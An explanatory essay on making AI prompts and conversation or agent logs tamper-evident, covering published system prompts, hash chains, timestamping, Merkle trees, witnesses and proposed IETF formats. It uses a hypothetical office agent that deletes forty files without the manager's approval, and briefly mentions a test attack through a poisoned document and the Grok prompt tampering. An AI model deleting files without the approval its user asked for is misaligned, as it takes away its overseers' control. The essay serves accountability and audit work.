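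xAI started publishing the prompts for its chatbot, Grok, under pressure. On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change.

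Both kinds of publication let outsiders compare versions. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares two and finds a long new section that forbids Claude to reproduce lyrics. Anthropic added it within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. The two published versions would be a good starting point for a court that wanted to know what Claude's instructions on lyrics were that summer.

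xAI's format is more convenient to check than a web page that its owner can overwrite, because GitHub keeps a history of changes. But the dates in that history need care, because anyone who uses the software can set them, including to mislead. Willison, for example, keeps a copy of Anthropic's prompts on GitHub, checks for changes once a day, and has openly backdated the older entries to match the dates Anthropic gives. An outsider's copy like his is also useful because the provider can't quietly edit it.

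Even a complete and correctly dated published prompt doesn't prove what the model received in a particular chat. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, its pages contain one version of the core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off". Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. The pages don't cover the API, and Willison notes that Anthropic publishes no prompt for Claude Code, where the hidden marker was. He also found that the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 omitted the descriptions of the model's tools. The published Fable 5.1 prompt also omits the rules about when Claude may end a conversation, though the model apparently still receives them.

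The published text also has a placeholder where the service inserts the current date and time, so its hash wouldn't match that of any prompt Claude received.

The Grok case shows a more basic problem, which is that a published prompt may not match the live one. Someone changed Grok's live prompt while avoiding xAI's own controls. If xAI had already been publishing its prompts, the public page would probably still have shown the approved version, unless the live service took its text directly from that page. The public might have noticed that the bot's behavior didn't fit the published prompt, but could not have found the instruction missing from the page.

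### Keeping a text secret while committing to it

Providers have some good reasons not to publish everything. If Anthropic published the wording and exact triggers of each reminder, users could imitate the reminders more convincingly and more easily avoid triggering them. Competitors could also copy a prompt that took months to refine, although Anthropic still publishes its core prompts, which suggests that it doesn't fear much harm from doing so.

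Protection against copying is probably the strongest argument for secrecy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how AI labs in China, where the company doesn't sell Claude, got access through resellers. Anthropic released a new model during one copying campaign, which it attributes to the company MiniMax, and the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to that model within 24 hours. Opponents who react that quickly would also react to a published list of detection methods.

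Thereallo replies that the Claude Code marker was trivial to avoid, for example by changing the address or the time zone, and so mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. Anthropic's statement that it had built stronger protections gives this some support. Secrecy about how a check works is easier to defend than secrecy about its existence. A dispute over a record can often be settled without revealing either, because the person asking usually needs to know only that the provider hasn't rewritten the hidden text since the conversation.

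A provider can offer that assurance without publishing the text. For each reply, it could calculate

commitment = Hash(random value ‖ hidden text)

and give the result to the user along with the answer. The provider keeps the random value and the hidden text. If a dispute arises, it gives both to a judge or an auditor, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with the one the user received months earlier.

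A fresh 32-byte random value for each reply makes it infeasible to guess the text behind a hash. Without it, hashing gives little protection to short or predictable text. The marked date sentence had only eight versions on any given day, so anyone could have hashed all eight and seen which one matched. Because the random value changes with each reply, an outsider also can't tell from the commitments whether two users received the same prompt. The provider may want to hide this while it tests a new prompt.

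To cover the cases above, the hidden text would have to include any appended reminder, the name of the model that answered and the reasoning in its original form. The provider would have to keep all of that text, but most of it is the same for many users, so storing it would take little space.

A hash can't prove that the model received the prompt the provider committed to. A provider could commit to a mild prompt and send the model a different one, and the commitment would show only that the mild prompt existed at the time. If an employee changed the live prompt without permission, as happened at xAI, the commitment software might also keep hashing the approved version. To avoid that mistake, the provider would have to hash the input just before it reaches the model, after every other program has made its additions.

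## How does cryptography make a log tamper-evident?

Hashing each reply separately would reveal a change to that reply, but not a missing exchange or two exchanges in the wrong order. To detect those changes, the hashes have to cover the log as a whole.

Suppose the company behind the office manager's agent keeps a plain log, a file with one line per message. Anyone who can write to the file can change a line and update any hash stored next to it to match, leaving no sign of the change in the file.

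### Chaining the entries

A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is message i, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. The table shows a chain of four messages and how it changes if the company rewrites message 2 as "Delete any duplicates." The four-character hashes are invented for readability.

| i | Message | Original hash | Hash after the change |
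|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager: "Tidy the shared drive." | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager: "Ask before deleting anything." | a94b | 03d7 |
| 3 | Agent: "I found 40 duplicates." | 5f20 | e6b8 |
| 4 | Manager: "Carry on." | d813 | 41ca |

If the company changes only the text, the check fails at message 2, because 7c1e and the new text give 03d7 while the log still has a94b. If the company also replaces a94b, the check fails at message 3, whose hash was computed from a94b. To pass the check, the company has to recompute every hash from message 2 to the end. A computer can do this almost instantly for four messages, and in perhaps a few seconds for four million.

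The rewritten log then passes every internal check. A log with its end cut off also passes, because the first three entries form a valid chain ending in 5f20.

Both kinds of tampering can be detected only if someone outside the company has the original last hash, d813, and knows that it belongs to entry 4. The company therefore has to give them that hash before it has a reason to change the log. This one hash is enough because it depends on every entry up to that point.

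The manager could keep the hash, provided the company signs it, together with the number of entries, when it sends each reply. The signature is needed because the manager is a party to the dispute and could have made the hash up. The company could then disown the signed hash only by claiming that someone had stolen its key. This works as long as the manager's software saves the signed hashes. If it doesn't, or if the manager and the company might be colluding against somebody else, a third party has to hold the evidence.

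### Asking an outsider for the time

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with a "digital safety-deposit box", in which a client sends a document to a service that records the time and keeps a copy. The service can read the document, has to store it, and may lose it. If the client instead sends only a hash, and the service signs the hash and the time together and returns the result, the service can't read the document and doesn't need to keep anything. But it could still sign a false date to please a client.

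The internet standard for timestamps, published ten years later, leaves that risk in place. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) requires the timestamping authority to use a trustworthy clock and a signing key reserved for timestamps. The authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and the timestamp does not identify the requester. Anyone relying on a timestamp has to trust the authority's honesty, clock and key.

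These timestamps can also be too coarse for AI agents. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its timestamps, a reader can tell which of two came first only if they are further apart than their combined margins of error. If each is accurate to within one second, two timestamps 1.5 seconds apart have no provable order. An agent may make several tool calls in that time, so the hash chain has to record their order.

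Haber and Stornetta designed their linking scheme to work even if the timestamping service was dishonest. The service numbers its certificates, and each one includes the time, client and document hash from the previous request, along with a hash of the earlier links. The service also tells each client who made the next request. If the service tried in June to issue a certificate dated March, the new document's hash would be missing from the March certificates that other clients already hold. A suspicious reader can ask the next client for their certificate, then the client after that, and so on. The only way left to cheat is to fake a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious reader would check.

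In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) shortened that search. They proposed combining each day's hashes into one and printing it in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. To backdate a document, a forger would have to replace the microfilm in every library.

A timestamp shows only that a text existed by a certain time, and the text may be much older. To show that a text is no older than a given date, the writer has to include something nobody could have predicted before then, such as the hash in that morning's newspaper. A provider could easily add such a value to its log every day.

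Timestamping works best as a routine. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that timestamps all its documents as it creates them, before anyone knows which will turn out to be incriminating. If the company later wants to change one, it can't do so undetected. This argument suits a provider with millions of conversations, most of which nobody will dispute. It suits the office manager's case less well, because someone who has just lost a signed contract complains within the hour, and a company that timestamps its log at midnight would have the rest of the day to rewrite it. For agents that can do immediate damage, the provider should therefore send the signed hash with every reply.

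### Keys that last for one entry

An intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log also gets the keys stored on it, and can re-sign any entry that no outsider has a hash of. Sending every entry to a second machine straight away would prevent this. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for the same purpose. Their own scheme is for machines that can reach a trusted computer only now and then. It works like this:

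1. The logging machine and the trusted computer share a secret starting key, A₀.
2. For entry j, the machine extends the hash chain and uses key Aⱼ to calculate an authentication code for the latest hash. Only someone with that key can calculate the code.
3. The machine computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key A₅₀₁. Reversing a hash function is infeasible, so the intruder can't recover A₅₀₀ or any earlier key, and can't produce a valid code for an altered version of an earlier entry. The trusted computer still has A₀, from which it can calculate every later key and check the whole log. The intruder can delete old entries but can't replace them with false ones. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property "forward integrity" in 1997.

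Entries written after the break-in have no such protection, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. The scheme protects an honest provider against an intruder, or against an employee who can access only the logging machine. More importantly for AI records, it doesn't protect users against a provider that also runs the trusted computer, since that provider has A₀ and can rewrite everything. To protect users from the provider, someone independent would have to hold A₀.

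### Proving one entry among a million

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the keeper of the log may be dishonest from the first entry. The keeper must therefore prove its good behavior repeatedly, and with a hash chain each proof is slow. To show that an old entry leads to the latest hash, the keeper has to supply data for every entry since. In a log of 80 million events, this could take 800 MB, while Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 KB.

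The saving comes from arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. For the four messages above, the keeper first hashes each message, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

a₁ = H(m₁), a₂ = H(m₂), a₃ = H(m₃), a₄ = H(m₄)

b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄)

root = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)

Suppose the manager has the signed root and wants proof that message 2 is in the log. The company sends a₁ and b₂. The manager's software hashes the text of message 2 to get a₂, combines it with a₁ to get b₁, and combines that with b₂. If the result equals the root, the message was in the log when the company signed. Cryptographers call this an inclusion proof.

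Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. On a single processor core in 2009, the prototype logged 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

An inclusion proof can contain the hashes of other people's messages, though not the messages themselves. Each entry therefore needs its own random value, as the commitments in the previous section do. Without one, the recipient could guess a short neighboring message, such as "Carry on," and confirm the guess by hashing it.

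Inclusion proofs don't show that the keeper has left the older entries alone. That takes a consistency proof. Suppose the manager's software saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log has since grown to eight. The new root is then

new root = H(old root ‖ c)

where c is the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The company sends c, and the software does a single calculation. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are the same as before. Other sizes need a few more hashes. In *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), Russ Cox works through a log that grows from 7 entries to 13, which takes six.

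The best-known logs of this kind contain the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached a genuine website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how these logs work. The logs are public, so a bank can search them for a certificate it never requested. An AI provider can't publish its users' chats for strangers to search. It could publish the roots, and users could then check the entries for their own conversations, but a false entry about someone who never checks might go unnoticed. Xing and colleagues adapt the tree to private accounts in which chats can branch.

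### Two versions of one log

A dishonest company could also keep two logs. It could give the manager and the court signed roots and proofs from different logs, one in which message 2 reads "Ask before deleting anything" for the manager, and one in which it reads "Delete any duplicates" for the court. Each log only grows, so every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds. This is called a split view, and neither the manager nor the court can detect it alone.

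If they compare roots, they can prove the fraud without reading any messages, because the company has signed two different roots for the same log at the same size. Once the logs have diverged, the company can't merge them again without failing a consistency check. Cox points out that it must therefore keep showing the victim the false version forever, and that a single comparison with another user, or one mistake about which version to show someone, would expose it.

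Somebody has to make that comparison. Crosby and Wallach want users' software to pass every signed root on to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Users can also exchange roots directly, which researchers call gossip. Gossip suits a chat service with millions of users, provided their apps support it. But if the provider writes the apps, the provider also controls the comparison.

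Independent witnesses are a more practical answer. A witness is an organization that stores the last root it saw, asks the keeper for a consistency proof whenever there is a new root, and signs the new root only if the proof succeeds. It never sees the conversations. The user's software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures the software requires determines how many witnesses the company must corrupt to create a split view. Suppose there are five witnesses and the software requires three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so a split view would need only one dishonest witness to sign both roots. If the software requires four signatures, any two groups share at least three members, so the company would have to corrupt three witnesses. However, the log would then stop whenever two witnesses were offline.

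The company shouldn't choose its own witnesses. In a second scheme by Haber and Stornetta, the document's hash determines who has to sign. If half of all candidates were corrupt and 80 had to sign, a forger would need to try about 2⁸⁰ (a million billion billion) versions of the document before the hash selected 80 accomplices. Getting 80 strangers to respond to every request is impractical, but a few well-known organizations that distrust one another may work just as well. Maniatis and Baker (2002) link the histories of such services in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*. Rival AI companies could do this by logging each other's roots every hour.

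### What a public blockchain adds

A public blockchain such as Bitcoin's is a hash chain copied across thousands of computers. Rewriting an old block would require an enormous amount of computation. A root placed in a block works much like one printed in a newspaper, and a reader can still check it after the provider and the timestamping service have closed.

OpenTimestamps is a free timestamping system. To keep fees low, it combines hashes from many users in a Merkle tree and puts only the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Each user keeps the short path from their own hash to that root.

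The date is approximate because the time in a Bitcoin block can be off by an hour or two. That is precise enough to show that a log existed before a lawsuit, but not to show whether the manager typed "Carry on" before or after the agent deleted the files.

The blockchain doesn't contain the conversation, so the hash is useless if every copy of the text is gone. It also doesn't prevent a split view by itself. A company could put one root in a transaction on Monday and a conflicting one in another transaction on Tuesday, then later mention only the convenient one. Readers need a rule, fixed in advance, about which transactions count. With such a rule, a blockchain gives everyone the same view of the roots, but for most chat services, a few witnesses could do that faster and with more accurate times.

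### False entries and missing ones

These methods protect an entry only once the keeper logs it. If the company had originally logged "Delete any duplicates", the false version would still have passed the hash chain, timestamp and Merkle proof checks. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert "garbage", and promise only that nobody can later hide or change it undetected.

Users can close part of this gap. If the manager's software receives an inclusion proof with every reply and checks it against the words on the screen, it will detect a false entry within seconds. It can't do the same for text that the manager never saw, such as a compaction summary, a hidden reminder or the name of the model. Those entries could be false from the start, and the manager would have nothing to compare them with.

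A log also can't show that an event was never logged. Numbering the entries reveals that entry 57 is missing, but a conversation that the company handles outside the log never gets a number. The user may have a screenshot of that conversation, but can't tell a court where in the log it should appear. If the service normally sends a signed receipt with every reply, the user's software could at least raise an alarm when one doesn't arrive. When an agent works unattended, there may be no user to notice the alarm, so the software that carries out the agent's actions would have to refuse any action without a receipt.

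### Records that outlive their signatures

A medical or employment dispute may depend on a conversation that is ten or twenty years old, and cryptographic methods don't always stay secure that long. Cox writes that SHA-1 was a reasonable hash function in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had shown a practical way to produce two different messages with the same SHA-1 hash.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems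 to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days before the announcement, they and six other companies, including Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell which signed records are at risk from quantum computers unless they know which algorithms were used. Hash functions such as SHA-256 are probably safe. The post-quantum standards replace methods for signing and exchanging keys, and one of them, SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions, so it would be vulnerable if they had a serious flaw. If hash functions are safe, hash chains and Merkle trees will remain secure, but the signatures on their roots may be at risk.

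Once outsiders can forge a company's signature, they can produce a signed chat that never took place. The company can also disown a genuine chat, because a signature alone doesn't prove when it was made. Even a signature from 2025, when nobody could have forged it, would no longer prove that a chat was genuine.

Bayer and colleagues showed in 1992 how to keep a signature trustworthy after the method used to make it fails. Before that happens, the owner of the record gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, on the document and its signature together. A later reader can then see that the signature already existed when only the real signer could have made it. The owner can renew the timestamp in the same way each time its method begins to look weak.

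The new timestamp must cover the document as well as the old certificate. Haber and Stornetta had suggested in 1991 that timestamping the old certificate alone was enough, and the 1992 paper corrects this. The old certificate contains only the document's hash, so if someone learns to make two documents with the same old hash, a new timestamp on the certificate alone fits both.

How much work renewal takes therefore depends on what has failed. If only the signatures are weak, a provider can renew a million records at once by timestamping the signed root of their tree, because the hashes still tie each record to that root. If the hash function is weak, the provider has to hash every text again with a new function. It can't do that for texts it has deleted, and privacy law may have required it to delete some.

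The owner also has to renew in time, and the December statement makes the deadline hard to judge, since the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. If a signed chat gets its first timestamp in January 2027, the other side can argue that someone forged it in late 2026. That argument fails if a newspaper published the chat's hash or several witnesses recorded it in 2025, because the date then doesn't depend on the company's signature.

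New records can carry post-quantum signatures from the start, but these are larger than the signatures they replace. A signature takes at least 2,420 bytes under ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for signing, and at least 7,856 under SLH-DSA, compared with 64 for a common current type. If the provider signed every short chat message separately, the signatures would be much longer than the messages. With a Merkle tree, the provider can sign one root for thousands of messages and give each user a copy of the signed root with a short inclusion proof.

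Signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers can still have weaknesses. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack affected no production systems. But a provider whose records have to last for decades would benefit from signing each root twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA. A forger would then have to break both schemes, which rest on different mathematics.

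## How can branching chats and agent runs be recorded verifiably?

The logs in the previous section grow only at the end, but chatbot users reword earlier questions, ask for second answers, delete conversations, or continue on a phone while the laptop still shows the old version. A single hash chain can't branch to hold two answers to the same question, and a deletion breaks it. Someone who wants to share two exchanges out of fifty also needs to prove that those two are genuine without revealing the rest.

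In June 2026 Xing and colleagues published a design for these cases, Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT). It has three levels:

1. Each question and its answer form one entry, and the entries along one line of conversation form a hash chain.
2. When the user rewords a question or regenerates an answer, a new branch starts at that point. The last hashes of all the branches go into a Merkle tree, and its root represents the conversation.
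3. The roots of all the user's conversations go into a second Merkle tree. The user's device and the provider both sign its root, the account root, together with the time.

A question enters the record only once it has an answer. If the service fails to return one, the question leaves no trace.

### One regenerated answer

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to end a lease (Q₁) and gets a general answer (A₁). The tenant then asks how much notice to give (Q₂), and the chatbot answers "one month" (A₂). The tenant presses the button for another answer and gets "three months" (A₂′). Leaving out the model settings, file information and times, the entries have these hashes:

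n₁ = H(0 ‖ Q₁ ‖ A₁)

n₂ = H(n₁ ‖ Q₂ ‖ A₂)

n₂′ = H(n₁ ‖ Q₂ ‖ A₂′)

Both answers to the second question build on n₁. Before the tenant pressed the button, the conversation had one branch and its root was n₂. With two branches, it becomes

conversation root = H(n₂ ‖ n₂′)

If the account contains one other conversation, with root d, the new account root is H(conversation root ‖ d). If the tenant then asks a follow-up question below the second answer, the new entry's hash, n₃, replaces n₂′, and the conversation root becomes H(n₂ ‖ n₃). The first answer stays in the tree throughout.

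The tenant's phone needs to store only the last account root and its two signatures, because the server sends the rest of what it needs to check a new root. The server sends the new entry, the material that links n₁ to the old account root, and the new account root with the provider's signature. The phone repeats the calculations and signs the new root only if the results match.

Suppose the tenant gives one month's notice and loses the deposit. The provider can't remove "one month" from the conversation, and the tenant can't remove "three months", without changing a root that both have signed. The timestamps show that "three months" came second, but the record can't show which answer the tenant relied on.

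VCT covers reworded questions and regenerated answers, but not replies that the user rewrites, as on Character.AI. A service could store such a reply as a new branch, but the user's words would then be in the answer field, as if the model had written them. Each entry would need another field to record who wrote the reply.

### Deleted conversations and second devices

When the user deletes a conversation, the service removes or hides the text and replaces the conversation's root:

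deleted root = H("DEL_SESSION" ‖ old root ‖ time of deletion)

The account therefore keeps a trace of the conversation and of when it was deleted. Someone who saved a complete copy can still recompute the old root from it and show that the copy is genuine.

A phone and a laptop on the same account work separately until one of them requests an update from the server. If both have continued the same conversation, the update keeps both continuations as branches. To delete a conversation, a device must have the latest account root, and the other devices must accept the deletion before they can add anything. Otherwise the phone could add a message to a conversation that the laptop had just deleted.

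A second device also helps expose a split view. The devices fetch the latest state, pause all chats, and compare their signed roots over an encrypted channel. If the roots differ, the user has two contradictory statements signed by the provider. This check doesn't require outside witnesses, but someone who owns only a phone can't do it.

The procedure that Xing and colleagues specify for auditors to check this evidence is flawed because it accepts any two different account roots with valid signatures. Even an honest provider signs a new root after every message, so a user could present Monday's and Tuesday's roots as proof of fraud. Numbering the roots would probably solve this, since an honest provider wouldn't sign two different roots with the same number.

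VCT also checks for messages that the server withholds and delivers later. If a message from the phone reaches the laptop late, and its timestamp shows that it already existed when the laptop last asked for an update, the laptop rejects it and treats it as evidence against the server. This check depends on accurate clocks, because a laptop whose clock runs a minute fast could reject a message from an honest server and wrongly treat it as evidence of withholding.

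### Sharing part of a conversation

To share part of a conversation, the user selects the exchanges to include. The server proves to the user's device that the selected exchanges belong to the signed account, then builds a separate hash chain from them, and both sides sign its last hash. The recipient can recompute the chain and check both signatures without contacting the provider. The proof still works if the user later deletes the original conversation.

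The new chain has no links to the exchanges that the user left out, which protects the user's privacy but also hides the gaps. If the tenant shares only the "one month" answer, the recipient sees a valid fragment with two signatures and no sign that the chatbot later gave a different answer. OpenAI's objection in the Raine case, that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, could apply equally to this fragment. A court would need the whole conversation, or at least entry numbers that show how many exchanges are missing.

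### Speed and storage

Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a single Windows computer and repeated each measurement 50 times. The timings cover only the cryptography and the work in memory, not the model's response time, the network or the disk. The short exchanges in the table contain about 41 bytes of text, and the long ones contain about 21 KB, including a 4 KB question, a 16 KB answer and some details of an attached file.

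| Operation | Almost empty account, short exchanges | 100 conversations, short exchanges | 20 conversations, long exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, continue, branch or delete a conversation | 0.26–0.31 ms | 6.8–7.4 ms | 8.5–9.1 ms |
| Merge changes from several devices | 0.26–0.31 ms | 18.5 ms | 58.3 ms |
| Compare roots between two devices | 0.26–0.31 ms | 0.31–0.34 ms | 0.31 ms |
| Check a shared fragment | 0.17 ms | 0.23–0.24 ms | 1.52 ms |

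Even 58 milliseconds is hard to notice in a service that takes seconds to answer. The prototype recalculates parts of the trees that haven't changed, so skipping those parts would make it faster. But a large provider would have to run these calculations for millions of accounts at once, which the tests did not cover.

The hashes, signatures and other security data for the 20 conversations took up 20,896 bytes. That was 0.9% of the 2.3 MB of text when the exchanges were long, but about three times the size of the text when they were short. Many real exchanges fall between these lengths, and if they averaged 2 KB, the overhead would still be only about 9%. These figures are for an account at one moment, and the security data keeps growing as the user and the provider sign new roots.

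### What the two signatures leave open

VCT works only if the provider takes part, and a provider that expects lawsuits may not want to give its users signed evidence. The user's signature is also weaker evidence if the provider writes the app. The device derives the user's signing key from the login password and a random key stored on the device, so an app that can read both could sign anything in the user's name. Changing the password also changes the signing key, and the design does not cover replacing keys or recovering from a stolen one.

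The user still has to take the model's name on trust, and the entries have no field for hidden instructions. After compaction, the record could mislead a reader, because it would contain an unbroken chain of exchanges although the model had received only a summary of most of them.

Xing and colleagues suggest combining VCT with proof of which software ran, but leave this to future work. A simpler first step would be to add a commitment to the full model input as another field in every entry.

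### Recording what an agent did

In a dispute over deleted files, the reader needs the command, its result and the permission for it. If one agent passed the work to another, the reader also needs that request. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight fields for every action. The last column of the table fills them in with invented details for the office manager's agent.

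| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Delete 40 files |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked the action, and their verdicts | Deletion allowed |
| Human approval | Who approved it, what they saw and when | Nobody |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The delete command with 40 file names |
| Effects | The result or error | 40 files deleted |
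| Context | The documents and earlier tool results used, with hashes | The list of duplicates |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's program and tools | The version installed that day |
| Delegation | The agent that asked for the action, and the authority it passed on | None |

This entry would show that nobody approved the deletion, but not why the agent didn't ask for approval, because no field holds the full model input or the compaction summary. Bindschaedler and colleagues also deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. They argue that it varies between providers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging it.

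If the approval field contains only text, the company's software could enter the manager's name without asking. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that in real use the approver sign the specific action.

The delegation field links the logs of different agents. Suppose the manager's agent asks a second agent, run by another company, to clear the contracts folder. The second agent's log entry includes the hash of the request in the first agent's log. An investigator can use that hash to trace the deletion back to the request, and neither company can later replace the request with a milder one, because the hash would no longer match.

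The log combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for each batch of actions, and the recorder publishes each batch's root on a public blockchain. The encrypted details of each action stay off the blockchain. The operator can give an auditor the key to three actions out of a thousand without revealing the others.

Most of the tests used simulated agent activity, in runs of up to 10,000 actions. Each action took a median of 48 microseconds to record and 512 bytes to store, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. A replay of 38 actions from five runs of a real coding agent showed a similar pattern. Based on 100 transactions on a test network, the researchers estimated that publishing the roots for 100,000 actions, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

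An intruder can rewrite a batch until the recorder publishes it. At one action per second, a batch of 100 actions gives the intruder up to 100 seconds, long enough for the office manager's agent to delete all forty files. Batches of 10 would reduce this to 10 seconds, at a cost of about $23 on the cheaper network.

The full system detected every change the researchers made to the log. This result was expected from the mathematics, so it mostly confirms that the code works. The search tests are more useful to a buyer. In a simulated attack through a poisoned document, a text search of the ordinary log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field in the new log returned only that one. But the researchers planted the failures and chose the questions themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

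Completeness is explicitly not a goal of the design, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log.

### Recording changes to the system

A log of actions may not explain why an assistant behaved differently in June than in May. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes also recording changes to the system, such as a new model, a new prompt template or a wider release, along with who approved each change and why. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank has to find out which version and prompt were in use and who had approved them. In many companies, this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

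Such a log could expose a business that tightens its system prompt after a complaint and then claims the new version was in use all along, because the change would have a dated entry. This works only if the business can't rewrite the log. The researchers' Python library doesn't ensure that, because it stores a hash chain in an ordinary file, without signatures or an outside copy of the last hash.

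Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. But a chain that someone had cut short, or recomputed after an edit, would also pass this check. Their wider design makes signatures and outside timestamps optional, but a business that expects disputes should use both. They call the overhead modest but publish no measurements.

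### Attempts at a common format

If every company uses its own format, courts and auditors have to learn a new one for each case. Several people have proposed common formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless the author renews it. A draft is taken more seriously if an IETF working group adopts it, but it can become a standard only after further review.

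*AIVS* (Agentic Integrity Verification Standard; Stone, 2026) describes a single file that contains an agent's log, a signature, the public key and a small program that checks them. The recipient can run the check offline with only Python. Despite its name, AIVS is an individual draft.

The hash in AIVS covers the name of the tool, the time, the cost and a few identifiers for each action, but not the most important parts, the tool's input and output. If the log shows that an agent used a delete tool on "contracts/signed.pdf", someone could change the input to "temp/old-copy.pdf" and every hash would still match. Stone explains that leaving out the input and output lets software shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. But software could make those changes before hashing, as the draft already requires for passwords.

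The verification steps in the draft have another gap, because they don't check that the signed summary hash belongs to the log. One step checks the log's hash chain and another checks the signature on the summary hash, so someone could put a different log next to an old signature and both checks would pass. The file also supplies its own checking program, which a forger could replace with one that always reports success. Stone offers a separate copy of the program, and a careful recipient should use that copy after adding a check that the summary hash matches the log.

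*Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026) requires every event to have a signature and a hash that covers its contents. At the higher levels, the operator must also register the log's root with an outside service every day or every hour. The Legal AI Profile adds entries for a lawyer's approval, correction or rejection of the AI's output.

VAP also includes a test for missing entries:

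attempts = successes + refusals + errors

If a legal assistant logs 100 questions, 92 answers, 5 refusals and 3 errors, the outcomes add up to the number of questions, and deleting an embarrassing answer later would leave them one short. The draft overstates this check by presenting it as a guarantee against selective logging, because if the software logs neither a question nor its answer, both totals are 99 and the test passes. A separate draft, *VAP Framework* (Kamimura, 2026), aims only to describe the problem and start a discussion about whether the IETF should work on it.

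Two other projects have more support at the IETF, but neither was designed specifically for AI chats. One of them, vCon, is a container for conversations of any kind, from phone calls to text messages. *The JSON format for vCon* (Petrie, 2026) specifies how to store the conversation together with its metadata, related documents and any analysis. A shared container would make records easier to exchange, but a provider could still leave out the hidden instructions.

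The other project, SCITT, is for signed statements about products in a supply chain. The issuer registers a statement with a service that keeps a verifiable log, so that others can check the statement later. An AI provider could register the root of its conversation log this way every day, but SCITT doesn't define what a conversation record should contain.

| Proposal | Author | Status on December 5, 2026 |
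|---|---|---|
| AIVS | Stone | Individual draft, expires March 8, 2027 |
| VAP with the legal version | Yamakawa | Individual draft, expired in September 2026 |
| VAP Framework | Kamimura | Individual draft, expires January 22, 2027 |
| vCon format | Petrie | Working-group draft, expires May 4, 2027 |
| SCITT architecture | IETF working group | Published in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard |

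Two companion documents for SCITT are in progress, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. One describes how software should communicate with a SCITT service, and editors are preparing it for publication. The other covers the receipts the service issues, and the IETF's steering group is due to consider it on December 17.

### Sellers and users

Many advocates of tamper-evident AI logs sell them or stand to profit from them. Stone is affiliated with SwarmSync.AI, and one suggested use for the short version of AIVS is as an attachment to unsolicited sales messages. Yamakawa represents the company AILEX and the VeritasChain Standards Organization. The top level of VAP requires a yearly outside audit, which would create work for auditors. These interests don't make a format bad, but they are a reason for buyers not to rely on the word "verified" in a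 product description.

A buyer could reveal the main weakness of AIVS by copying a log, changing a file name in one tool call, and running the seller's check on the copy. If the check still passes, the log does not protect the record of what the agent did. The buyer can then delete the last ten entries and run the check again to see whether it detects the deletion.

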